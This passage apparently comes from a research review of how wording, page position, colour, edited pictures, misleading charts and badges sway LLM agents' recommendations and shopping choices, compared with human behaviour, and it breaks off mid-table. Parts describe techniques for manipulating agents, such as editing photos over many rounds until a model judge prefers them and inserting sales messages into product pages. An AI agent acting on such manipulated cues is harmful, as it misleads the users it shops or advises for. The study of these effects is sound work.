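People rarely ask an assistant to choose between two lotteries, but they do ask whether to take a job or start a treatment. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 such scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. In the gain version, the user has a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and in the loss version, a 40% chance of not getting one. Across the study, the chance of success was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain, with a short explanation.

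This test resembles attribute framing more than the disease problem, because it presents only one proposal and changes the wording of one feature. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, but it flipped between yes and no in only 0.63%.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
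| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

Of the 2,153 answers that changed, most were more cautious under loss wording than under gain wording, with 1,301 going from uncertain to no and 681 from yes to uncertain. The models also rated the proposal as riskier under loss wording, especially when success was unlikely. Three people rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and agreed that those from loss wording made the proposals sound riskier.

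Zhang and colleagues also measured the noise floor. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and put each one to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. Answers to identical input disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the effect. (Giving both probabilities in one sentence brought disagreement down to roughly the noise floor.)

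The three models behind this average differed widely. In a slightly different count, which pairs runs with the same run number, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%. The noise floor of 7.1% is also an average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could be exceeding its own noise level by quite a small amount in these conversational prompts.

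How much these changes matter depends on how an agent uses the answers. If it acts only on a clear yes, a change from uncertain to no makes no practical difference, because the agent does nothing in either case. Only changes into or out of yes would alter what it does, and these occurred in 11% to 13% of cases. That is well below a third, but far more than the 0.63% that were outright reversals.

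Some of this variation may be reasonable. Someone who writes about the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a human adviser might reasonably take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that variation can be justified when the user's preferences are unclear. They didn't test people on the same scenarios, so their results can't show whether the models are more or less sensitive to wording than human advisers.

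### Why reasoning models look steady in one study and not the other

GPT-5.1 was nearly unaffected by gain and loss wording in the gambles, but GPT-5 changed its advice in a third of cases in the other study. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies and showed the same contrast, so the use of different models can't fully explain the difference.

Part of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Models score well on frame consistency when they follow average payoffs for both gains and losses. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a model's advice stayed the same when only the description changed. A model can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

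The tasks also differ in whether the answer can be calculated from the text. With the gambles, a model can multiply 5,000 by 0.8 to get 4,000, which is more than 3,500. Even in the closest pair, the expected values are 33 and 32.64, so the calculation still favors one option. The startup question omits how much the user could gain or lose. Reasoning can bring up more considerations, but it can't supply the missing numbers, so there is more room for the wording to influence the answer.

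A formula from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, makes this more precise. Huang models the probability that a model endorses a course of action as

σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's underlying stance is θ, from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). The push from the wording is m, added under one wording and subtracted under the other, and s is how gradually the model moves from no to yes as its stance changes.

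With a push of 0.1 and an s of 0.1, a model with a stance of 0.6 endorses the action 99.9% of the time under one wording and 99.3% under the other, and an experimenter would probably call it invariant. With a stance of 0, the same push gives 73% and 27%. The wording is equally strong in both cases, but its effect is noticeable only when the model is close to undecided.

Huang fitted the formula to moral dilemmas, but the same reasoning applies here. A reasoning model that has calculated which gamble pays more has a clear preference, whereas many of the advice scenarios probably leave it close to undecided. On this account, reasoning models' steady choices in gambles show that they can find the better option when there is one, but are weak evidence of how wording affects them when the options are evenly matched.

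The other likely cause is the "uncertain" answer, which was involved in 98.1% of the changes in advice and wasn't available in the gambles. With three answers, a small influence can change the result at two boundaries, one between yes and uncertain and one between uncertain and no. A change from yes to no has to cross both, which is why it is rare. But removing "uncertain" wouldn't necessarily reduce the changes to 0.63%, because the model would then have to choose yes or no in all the cases where it now answers "uncertain", and the wording might determine which it chooses.

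These explanations are compatible, and the existing studies can't separate them. An experiment could do so by giving the same reasoning models gambles worded as gains or as losses, with equal and unequal average payoffs, each with and without an "uncertain" answer. If calculation matters, wording should have an effect mainly when the average payoffs are equal. If the extra answer matters, removing it should shrink the effect.

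### When "no" is the easy answer

The wording of a question can also change whether a model must answer yes or no to express the same opinion. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested this on GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. One of their studies used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked about taking an action in one version and about not taking it in the other, so a consistent respondent who answers no to one should answer yes to the other.

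The models often answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference between the two versions was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models. Because people and models faced the same dilemmas, this is a fairer comparison than any in the gain-loss experiments above. But Cheung and her co-authors regard the models' tendency to say no as a new bias that people don't have. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

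Cheung and colleagues also found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This preference is not an effect of gain and loss wording, because acting and doing nothing are different options rather than two descriptions of the same option.

The bias towards answering no doesn't seem to come directly from human writing. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to be a chatbot had a strong bias towards no. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments.

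Huang repeated the test on ten newer models in 23 reasoning settings, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The general-purpose models listed in the gain-loss experiments above are all older than these. Huang used 20 moral dilemmas and varied the question, the order of the answers and their labels independently. This matters because a model that keeps answering no may be biased by the wording of the answers, by their position on the page, or against affirming what the question proposes.

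The causes of the bias differed between models. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of 0.91 towards no, of which 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias on the ordinary yes/no test. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced yes and no, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, which the ordinary test can't detect.

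Reasoning changed these biases but did not reliably remove them. Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting showed only small biases, but each of the 23 settings had at least one bias that was clearly different from zero. The models' underlying opinions were steadier than their yes/no answers. When Huang let the models state decisions in their own words and had another model classify them, the classifications closely matched the models' numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

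## How do position, colour and size on the page affect agents' choices?

Agents click a listing more often when it is near the top of the page, and usually also when it is larger or has a coloured background. Position affects even agents that receive only a list of products instead of seeing the page. Most of these effects go in the same direction as in people, but some of the agents' preferences vary between models and have no obvious human counterpart.

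### Restyling one listing

Yu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of visual styling, changing a listing's style code (CSS) but not its text. They took pages showing laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news stories on NPR, and restyled the first listing on each page. The 48 variants covered background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, sharpness, the size of the card (the box that holds a listing's picture and text), the listing's place in the order, and its region of the page, such as the header or sidebar.

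Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's computer-use agent and three small open models to find the best laptop, hotel or story. Each agent saw one window of the page at a time, described every listing in it, and then either scrolled or clicked. They ran 50 trials of each variant and compared how often the agent clicked the restyled listing with how often it clicked the original. The table gives click rates averaged over the websites.

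| Version of the listing | OpenAI's agent | UI-TARS 7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1v-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first on the page | 36.4% | 25.6% | 32.0% | 28.0% |
| With its most successful background colour | 49.6% | 36.3% | 61.0% | 77.0% |
| Moved to the end | 0.8% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved to the sidebar | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% |

The second row shows each agent's best result, so it overstates the effect of a typical colour. Changing the background colour raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colours. The effect of a colour also varied by agent. One shade of purple cut GLM's click rate from 28% to 6% but raised the OpenAI agent's from 36.4% to 44.5%.

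The evidence on card size is weaker than the average suggests. Compared with a card shrunk to 80% of its original size, a card enlarged to 120% got 12 points more clicks and one enlarged to 150% got 20 points more. But neither enlarged card's result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and UI-TARS clicked the shrunken card more often than the original. A larger card is also easier to hit by accident, because a click anywhere inside the card counted as a choice. Yu and colleagues told the agents in the prompt not to click the centre of the page, so stray clicks were probably a concern.

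Typeface and text colour had little consistent effect. Yu and colleagues say the same of text size, but the two largest text sizes passed the statistical test that the enlarged cards failed, and the largest raised UI-TARS's click rate from 25.6% to 40.9%. With about fifty variants tested, two or three would pass by chance, so these borderline results don't show whether text size or card size matters more.

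Blurring only the picture made little difference to most agents, but blurring the whole card had a large effect. The click rate of OpenAI's agent fell from 36.4% to 6.4% with the slightest blur and to 2% with the strongest. This suggests that the agents chose mainly by reading the text. Qwen was an exception, since a slight blur on the picture alone cut its click rate from 32% to 6%.

Blurring a card can hide the price and the rating, so it changes more than presentation. Yu and colleagues argue that people cope with blur better than agents do, by using context. However, the human research they cite is about recognising objects in blurred images, and a traveller who can't read a hotel's price may well skip that hotel too. The study had no human participants. All its comparisons with people come from earlier research, such as eye-tracking studies of web pages, so it can show at most that agents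 and people respond in the same direction.

### Did the agents notice the listing?

Yu and colleagues tried to measure whether the agent noticed the restyled listing separately from whether it chose that listing. To do this, they had another model check whether the agent mentioned the listing in its written reasoning.

Much of the effect of order on OpenAI's agent probably comes from whether it notices the listing. When the listing moved to the end of the page, the share of trials in which the agent mentioned it fell from 64.8% to 14.8%. The agent may often have picked something before it scrolled that far. Qwen's mentions fell much less, from 55% to 42%, while its clicks fell from 32% to 12%, so it often noticed the listing at the end of the page but chose another.

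The gap between noticing and choosing is even wider for GLM, which mentioned the listing in 92% of trials when it was in the header but clicked it in 14%. An orange background raised GLM's clicks from 28% to 66%, while its mentions fell from 41% to 35%. This doesn't fit well with Yu and colleagues' view that bright backgrounds attract the agent's attention. GLM also clicked the orange listing almost twice as often as it mentioned it, which casts some doubt on mentions as a measure of noticing.

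### Eight products in one screenshot

Long pages make position effects hard to interpret because an agent may stop scrolling. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by showing the agent all the products in one screenshot. Their simulated shop, ACES, displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent has to find a good product of a given type, such as a stapler, toothpaste or washing machine, for a typical person. It explains its reasoning and picks one.

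Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with extended reasoning off or unavailable.

To separate the influence of position from everything else, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a score U(j), which adds up the contributions of its position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and remaining appeal. The probability that the agent picks product j is

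exp(U(j)) / [exp(U(1)) + … + exp(U(8))].

For Claude Sonnet 4, placing a product in the top row adds 1.224 to its score. That multiplies the odds of the model choosing it by exp(1.224), or about 3.4.

If all eight products were identical, an agent that ignored position would pick each place 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply these rates instead:

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
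|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column choices differ. Only GPT-4.1 picks the top left corner most often, as a person would if they started reading there and stopped at the first good product. Claude Sonnet 4 favours the middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tends towards the right. A seller who paid for the top left corner would sell far more than average through GPT-4.1 but slightly less than average through Claude Sonnet 4.

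Position can outweigh real differences between products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row raises a product's chance of being chosen about as much as an extra quarter of a star in its rating. It would also offset a 113% price increase, compared with 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Those figures look much larger than Ursu's estimate for Expedia, where one position was worth $1.92 to travellers on average. Four positions, the length of a row in ACES, would be worth less than $8 on a hotel booking. We can't use this gap to work out how much more weight agents give to position than people do, because the two studies used different products, layouts and statistical models, and ACES had no human participants.

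### Could the top row be a sensible clue?

Real shops often put their most popular products first, so an agent might treat a high position as evidence of quality. Allouah and colleagues tested whether an instruction could change this by telling the agents to ignore position and judge only the product information. In another version, they added that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows how often each model would pick from the top row if all products were identical, calculated from the published estimates. An agent that ignored position would do so 50% of the time.

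| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

Telling agents to ignore position had only a small effect. An agent deliberately using position as a clue could have stopped when told to, so most of the preference for the top row probably isn't a considered judgement about quality.

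Mentioning the user's sensitivity to price reduced position bias more in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. It gives the agent a clear reason to prefer one decent stapler to another, which the ordinary prompt lacks because it states no user requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash overcorrected and slightly favoured the bottom row.

### Position without a page

Allouah and colleagues also ran a version of ACES that replaced the screenshot with structured data. The agent received a list of eight records, each with a title, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, but no images. Any position effect in this version couldn't come from how the model reads a screenshot.

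The position effects persisted. If the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first record 30% of the time and the last 4%, with a steady decline in between. GPT-4.1 would choose the first 27% of the time and every other record between 8% and 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third most often, at 22%, but its figures are less precise because they come from only 100 rounds per category.

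ACES randomly labelled some products "Sponsored" and one product "Overall Pick", an endorsement by the shop. These badges became more influential. The next table shows how often the agent chooses a product with each badge if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time.

| Model | "Sponsored", screenshot | "Sponsored", structured data | "Overall Pick", screenshot | "Overall Pick", structured data |
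|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 5.4% | 24.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 1.8% | 19.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 8.9% | 42.6% | 72.7% |

One possible reason is that a badge takes up only a small part of a screenshot, but in a record it is a field like any other. Allouah and colleagues didn't test this. Responding to the badges isn't necessarily a mistake, because the agent had no information showing that ACES assigned them at random.

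Advertising could still work on these agents despite the "Sponsored" penalty, because advertisers usually pay for a prominent place as well as getting the label. On the screenshot, being in the top row helped a product much more than the label hurt it with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and slightly more with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Testing an agent on a single screenshot or list leaves out much of ordinary shopping. In a talk about the project, Allouah and colleagues point out that their agent doesn't scroll, read reviews or go back and forth between products. The results show how position affects a choice among products already presented to the agent, but not how many products it would look at on a longer page.

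### What changes when the model is updated

While Allouah and colleagues were working on the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers repeated a test in which only the products' positions varied. If the products had been identical, the preview version would have picked from the top row 48% of the time, and the release version 64%. The popularity of individual products changed too. One Fitbit watch's share of choices fell by 25 percentage points, and a different lamp became the most popular.

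A model's behaviour can also change without a new version name. Allouah and colleagues ran the main screenshot experiment in August 2025 and again in late September. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were stable, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias towards the top row had clearly grown, with that row's implied share of choices rising from 59% to 66%.

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and report in a poster with the same title as the paper that position effects still differ from model to model. A measured position effect therefore applies to a particular model at a particular time, and a shop that rearranged its page to suit one agent might have to do so again after the next update.

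### Opening a listing and choosing it

On Expedia, rank affected which hotels people clicked but not whether they booked a hotel they had clicked. ACES can't measure these two effects separately, because the agent goes straight to its final choice. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) looked at both stages. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different reasoning settings and compared them with field data on human shoppers.

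The agents searched more extensively than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank affected them less. This is the best evidence that agents are less affected than people by a layout cue. The difference may be because people get tired or bored and stop looking, while an agent needs little more than time and computing to open another listing. However, the human data come from real shoppers with their own goals, so they aren't a matched baseline.

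Unlike people, the agents were also least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Wadi and Ma compare this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. A hotel that moves from the middle of a list to the bottom might therefore get more attention from an agent, though it would normally get less from people.

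At the final choice, position affected agents mainly at lower reasoning settings, and more reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed one. This fits the earlier finding by Ge and colleagues that the order of two gambles made almost no difference to reasoning models. The large position effects in ACES were measured without extended reasoning, so they may overstate the effect on agents that reason more.

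Several layout effects thus work in the same general direction for agents and people. Both favour the top of a page and, on average, options that stand out visually. Both tend to neglect sidebars, although the human evidence comes from separate studies. They differ in the middle of a list, where agents look least, and probably in a grid, where each model favours different columns.

Agents are less affected by rank than people are when deciding which listings to open. At the final choice, rank no longer influenced Ursu's travellers, and it influences agents less when they reason more. At low reasoning settings, an agent may open more hotels than a person would and still be influenced by their order when choosing which one to book.

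## Do more attractive pictures sway models and people alike?

Models and people both tend to choose the option with the more attractive picture. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It tested nine vision-language models and 154 people on edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. The effect went in the same direction for both, but its size is harder to compare. Some of the edits also changed what a hotel or house seemed to offer, so not all of the shift is a presentation effect. Cherep also led the 2025 study that inserted sales messages into a simulated shop.

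### Editing a picture until it wins

Cherep and colleagues started with 100 pictures for each of the four tasks. The houses had similar prices, and the job candidates were computer-generated. They used Google's image model Nano Banana to edit each picture once, with a simple instruction. For hotels, it was to make the space more appealing to travellers without changing its structure.

Further rounds of editing then produced a final version. One of the three methods for this worked as follows:

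1. A language model proposes a new editing instruction, for example for different light, background or framing, and the image model applies it.
2. Gemini 3 Flash acts as judge and compares the new picture with the best one so far, once in each order. If its two answers disagree, it tries again, up to three times.
3. If the new picture wins, it becomes the one to beat. If it loses, the judge's comments help with the next proposal.
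4. The process stops when several proposals in a row have failed, or after 30 rounds.

Cherep and colleagues also designed a competition method that keeps two rival pictures. Three judges vote between them, the method creates several challengers from the loser's editing instruction, and the best challenger replaces the loser. A third method uses a critic that comments on the editing instruction and never compares two pictures.

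Cherep and colleagues showed each of the nine models two pictures and asked, for example, which hotel it would recommend as a travel agent. The two pictures always showed different hotels. The models saw each pair in both orders, and the analysis left out pairs where the order changed the answer.

The models chose without prices, ratings or descriptions, which probably made pictures matter more than they would on a real page. When Yu and colleagues blurred only the picture in a full listing, most of their agents' choices barely changed.

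### What the models and the people chose

A single edit raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, and further editing usually added more. The table shows results for the competition method, averaged over the four tasks. The row for people comes from an experiment in which 64 participants made 30 choices each.

| Chooser | Original | One edit | Final version | Final minus original |
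|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 56.5% | 71.5% | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 53.2% | 72.3% | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 56.1% | 69.9% | 41.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4% | 56.4% | 67.9% | 37.5 |
| People | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% | 37.4 |
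| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 34.7 |

Each row adds up to about 150% rather than 100% because every version was compared with the other two. Across all three methods, people chose originals about 30% of the time and final versions 62% to 68% of the time. When people chose between an original and a final version, the published estimates imply that they picked the final version 66% of the time for products, 72% for hotels, 76% for houses and 83% for job candidates.

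This is good evidence that models share the human effect, but the comparison isn't precise enough to conclude from the last column that Qwen3-VL amplifies the effect and GPT-5.2 doesn't.

Cherep and colleagues left out a model's answer when it depended on the order of the two versions, but they kept all the human answers, including any that were close to a coin toss. This makes the models look more decisive than they would under the same rule. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs. It picks the final version in both orders for 42 of them and the original in both orders for 18, and its answer depends on the order for the other 40. If we leave out those 40, the final version wins 70% of the time. If we count each of them as half a win, it wins 62%. Counting the missing answers this way would move the models' rates closer to 50% but not past it, so models and people would still lean in the same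 direction.

The human sample is also small. For hotels edited with the critic's help, people chose the final version 37 points more often than the original, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. The true difference could plausibly be from 22 to 52 points, a range that includes every model's result in the table.

### Edits made to please a model

Repeated editing helped less with people than with models. With the competition method, going from one edit to the final version added 11 to 19 points for the models and 7.5 for people, and the gain for people was not quite statistically significant. Under all three methods, the gain from this step was smaller for people than for every model, although in one case by only a fraction of a point.

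That may be due more to the study's design than to how people respond to pictures. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge throughout, so the later rounds selected edits that appeal to a model. If people had been the judges, the final pictures might have appealed more to people than to models.

A second experiment compared the final versions from the three methods. The models chose the pictures made with the critic in only 13% to 31% of comparisons, depending on the model. The 50 people chose them 51% of the time and had no clear favourite among the methods. Cherep and colleagues caution that their human studies can't detect small differences, so people may have a mild preference that the experiment missed. But the gap between people and models is too large for the sample alone to explain. The missing answers may explain part of it. The rest of the gap suggests that even when all the pictures are attractive,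 models have strong preferences that people mostly don't share.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, found a related mismatch when they asked models whether an image persuasively supports a message. The models often answered yes because the image contained the kind of cue that can persuade people, even when people didn't find the image persuasive. Asking the models to reason step by step wasn't enough to fix this, so a model's judgment of a picture is a doubtful substitute for asking people.

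### The same hotel, or a better one?

Cherep and colleagues require the edited picture x to show the same object or scene as the original x₀, apart from permitted changes. They express this as a function I(x, x₀), which equals 1 if the picture meets the requirement and 0 otherwise, and they allow only pictures with a value of 1. Without this requirement, the editor could win by replacing a plain backpack with a nicer one.

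The main safeguard in practice was the instruction to leave the product, the building or the person's identity unchanged. Cherep and colleagues then checked the results by asking people to match originals to their final versions, in sets of ten. Two people attempted each of the 400 pairs, and both failed on only 11, ten of which showed job candidates.

So the pictures were still recognisable, but you could recognise a lobby by its windows and staircase even if the edit had added a fireplace. The editing instructions also allowed the language model to alter a hotel's amenities and told it to "avoid small superficial adjustments".

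Cherep and colleagues had a model describe the differences between the original and final pictures and group those differences into themes. The division into columns below is this report's own rough judgement.

| Task | Mostly presentation | May change the offer, or say something relevant about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Warm light, richer colours | Fireplaces, larger windows, city views, staff |
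| Houses | Twilight sky, glowing windows | Pools, patios, new siding, missing power lines |
| Job candidates | Office background, closer framing | Business dress, glasses |
| Products | Kitchen or garden setting, golden light | Different materials, a view of the inside |

Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some of the picture edits add minor amenities, so part of the shift in choices may be rational, just as it is reasonable for a buyer to prefer a house with a pool. They say they can't tell how large that part is.

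Suppose the Station hotel's lobby has a desk, a sofa and white walls, and the edited picture adds amber lamps, tall plants and a receptionist in a suit. Before the edit, travellers choose the Station and the Harbour equally often. Afterwards they choose the Station 72% of the time, the human figure for hotels. Cherep and colleagues describe such choices with the formula

P(Station) = σ(U(Station) − U(Harbour)),

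where U is the appeal of each picture and σ is the logistic function. A rise from 50% to 72% means that the edit added ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94, to the Station's appeal. If the lamps contributed 0.40 of this and the plants and receptionist 0.54, the lamps alone would have raised the Station to 60%. Ten of the 22 points would then come from the lighting. That split is invented, and the experiment can't provide the real one because it changed everything at once.

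Whether the other 12 points are a mistake depends on the hotel and the guest. If the Station has a receptionist at night, the new picture is useful to someone arriving at 1 a.m. If it doesn't, the picture is false, and an agent that relies on it gets the facts wrong, as a person would. A guest who only wants a bed for six hours may not care about plants or receptionists.

The list of themes doesn't show which changes swayed the models either. Cherep and colleagues tested the themes by writing them into a single editing instruction and applying it to 20 new pictures per task. In three of the four tasks, these pictures did significantly better than pictures edited with the simple instruction. The exception was products, perhaps because edits that suit a backpack don't suit a bed. A seller could therefore copy the themes without running the whole editing process. But this tests the themes together,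 so it doesn't show the effect of any single change, such as adding twilight or a swimming pool.

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to changing one thing at a time. It used portraits of 462 people with and without a beauty filter, keeping clothing, expression and background the same. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter. Seven small open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen2 and LLaVA 1.5, answered questions about the portraits, such as whether the person was confident or insecure.

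The filter made a significant difference in 86.2% of the 91 scenarios on average. In 94.8% of the scenarios about positive traits, the models were more likely to attribute the trait to the more attractive face, as people tend to do. These percentages don't measure the size of the shift. The human raters also used seven-point scales while the models chose between two words, so the study supports the claim that attractiveness sways both in the same direction, but it can't show which it sways more.

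### Pictures as part of a sales pitch

Advertisers also use pictures to make an argument. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this in conversations where one side tries to change the other's mind. In one scenario, the model plays Tom, who prefers Starbucks, and Jerry tries to win him over to a local café called The Bean Palace. Jerry's messages come from a fixed set and contain text alone, text with a written description of a picture, or text with the picture itself.

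The score rewards early and strong persuasion. If the model is first convinced at turn T, with an agreement of a out of 5, the score is

(a/5) / log₂(T + 1),

and if it is never convinced, the score is 0. A model that reaches an agreement of 4 at the third turn scores 0.8/2, or 0.4. These are the average scores for the commercial scenarios:

| Model | Text | Text and description | Text and picture |
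|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.402 | 0.469 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.330 | 0.442 | 0.540 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.372 | 0.436 | 0.471 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.433 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.116 | 0.202 | 0.246 |

Pictures made the pitch more persuasive for every model, but they also added content, such as a contrast between an impersonal chain store and a friendly barista. A description of the picture alone produced a good part of the gain, so the models were responding at least partly to what it depicted. Qiu and colleagues also adjusted the text to fit the picture, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of seeing the picture.

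The effect of pictures also depended on the model's role. When three of the models played a character like Tom, pictures raised the score by 0.148 for GPT-4o, 0.135 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.091 for Llama 4 Maverick. When the same models acted as assistants that had to follow the user's stated preference, pictures made almost no difference for GPT-4o (−0.014) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.002), but still raised the score by 0.109 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent with clear instructions may therefore be harder to sway than the table suggests. Qiu and colleagues didn't try to persuade any people, so we can't tell from their results whether people respond to the pictures in the same way.

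### Same numbers, different chart

Charts allow a cleaner test than photographs because a designer can redraw a chart without changing its data. For example, a bar chart might compare the Harbour at $180 with a rival at $176. If the axis starts at $170, the rival's bar is 40% shorter, although its room is only about 2% cheaper.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, drew 800 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data once honestly and once misleadingly, and asked ten models the same question about both versions. An upside-down axis significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing the chart affected nine, and cutting off the bottom of the axis affected seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was vulnerable to three of the eight tricks tested, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to six each. The study had no human participants.

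*ChartAttack* (2026) reports that misleading chart designs often moved models from the right answer to the particular wrong answer the design was meant to produce. The designs also made charts harder for people to understand, which is evidence of a shared weakness, at least in broad terms.

However, people and models don't necessarily misread the same charts. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on six chart tests, one of which includes deliberately misleading charts. On that test, the best model, GPT-4V, scored 37 percentage points lower than people when unusable answers counted as wrong. Across the tests, every model's pattern of errors differed reliably from people's.

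GPT-4V is an old model, and newer ones read charts much better. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) found that recent models outperform people on a modified version of a standard chart-reading test, but struggle to tell whether a chart is misleading unless the prompt gives them special guidance. An agent that can read every value on the hotel price chart may still not notice that the axis starts at $170.

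## How do agents respond to defaults, badges and claims of popularity?

Most agents are more likely to choose a product if the shop has preselected it, recommended it or labelled it as popular, though some models barely react to these cues. In a grocery-shop experiment first run on people, agents followed the cues far more often than people had. The cues have the most effect when the options are otherwise similar. More reasoning seems to reduce the effect of defaults but not of labels.

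### One sentence added to a product page

The widest test so far used ABxLab, the system behind the simulated shop where Cherep and colleagues inserted sales messages. ABxLab rewrites each page before the agent receives it. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs, and its task is to put "the best product" in the cart. It works from text alone, must visit both tabs before deciding, and can take at most ten actions.

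Cherep and colleagues used 50 pairs of products, with both products in a pair from the same category. Their ratings differed by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. The researchers tested ten messages, placing each on the first product, the second or neither. They then repeated the experiment on new pairs with equal ratings, and again on those pairs with equal prices as well. In total, they ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models.

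Besides the best-seller claim, the two-for-one offer and the no-returns notice, the messages included a "top pick" from the review site Wirecutter, a claim that more than 50,000 people had bought the product, a one-hour deadline, free shipping, and a warning that a newer version existed. In the analysis, a negative message counts as a push towards the other product. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the unmatched products.

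The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of ending up in the cart. The first four columns of figures come from the unmatched pairs.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Message | Message, equal ratings | Message, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
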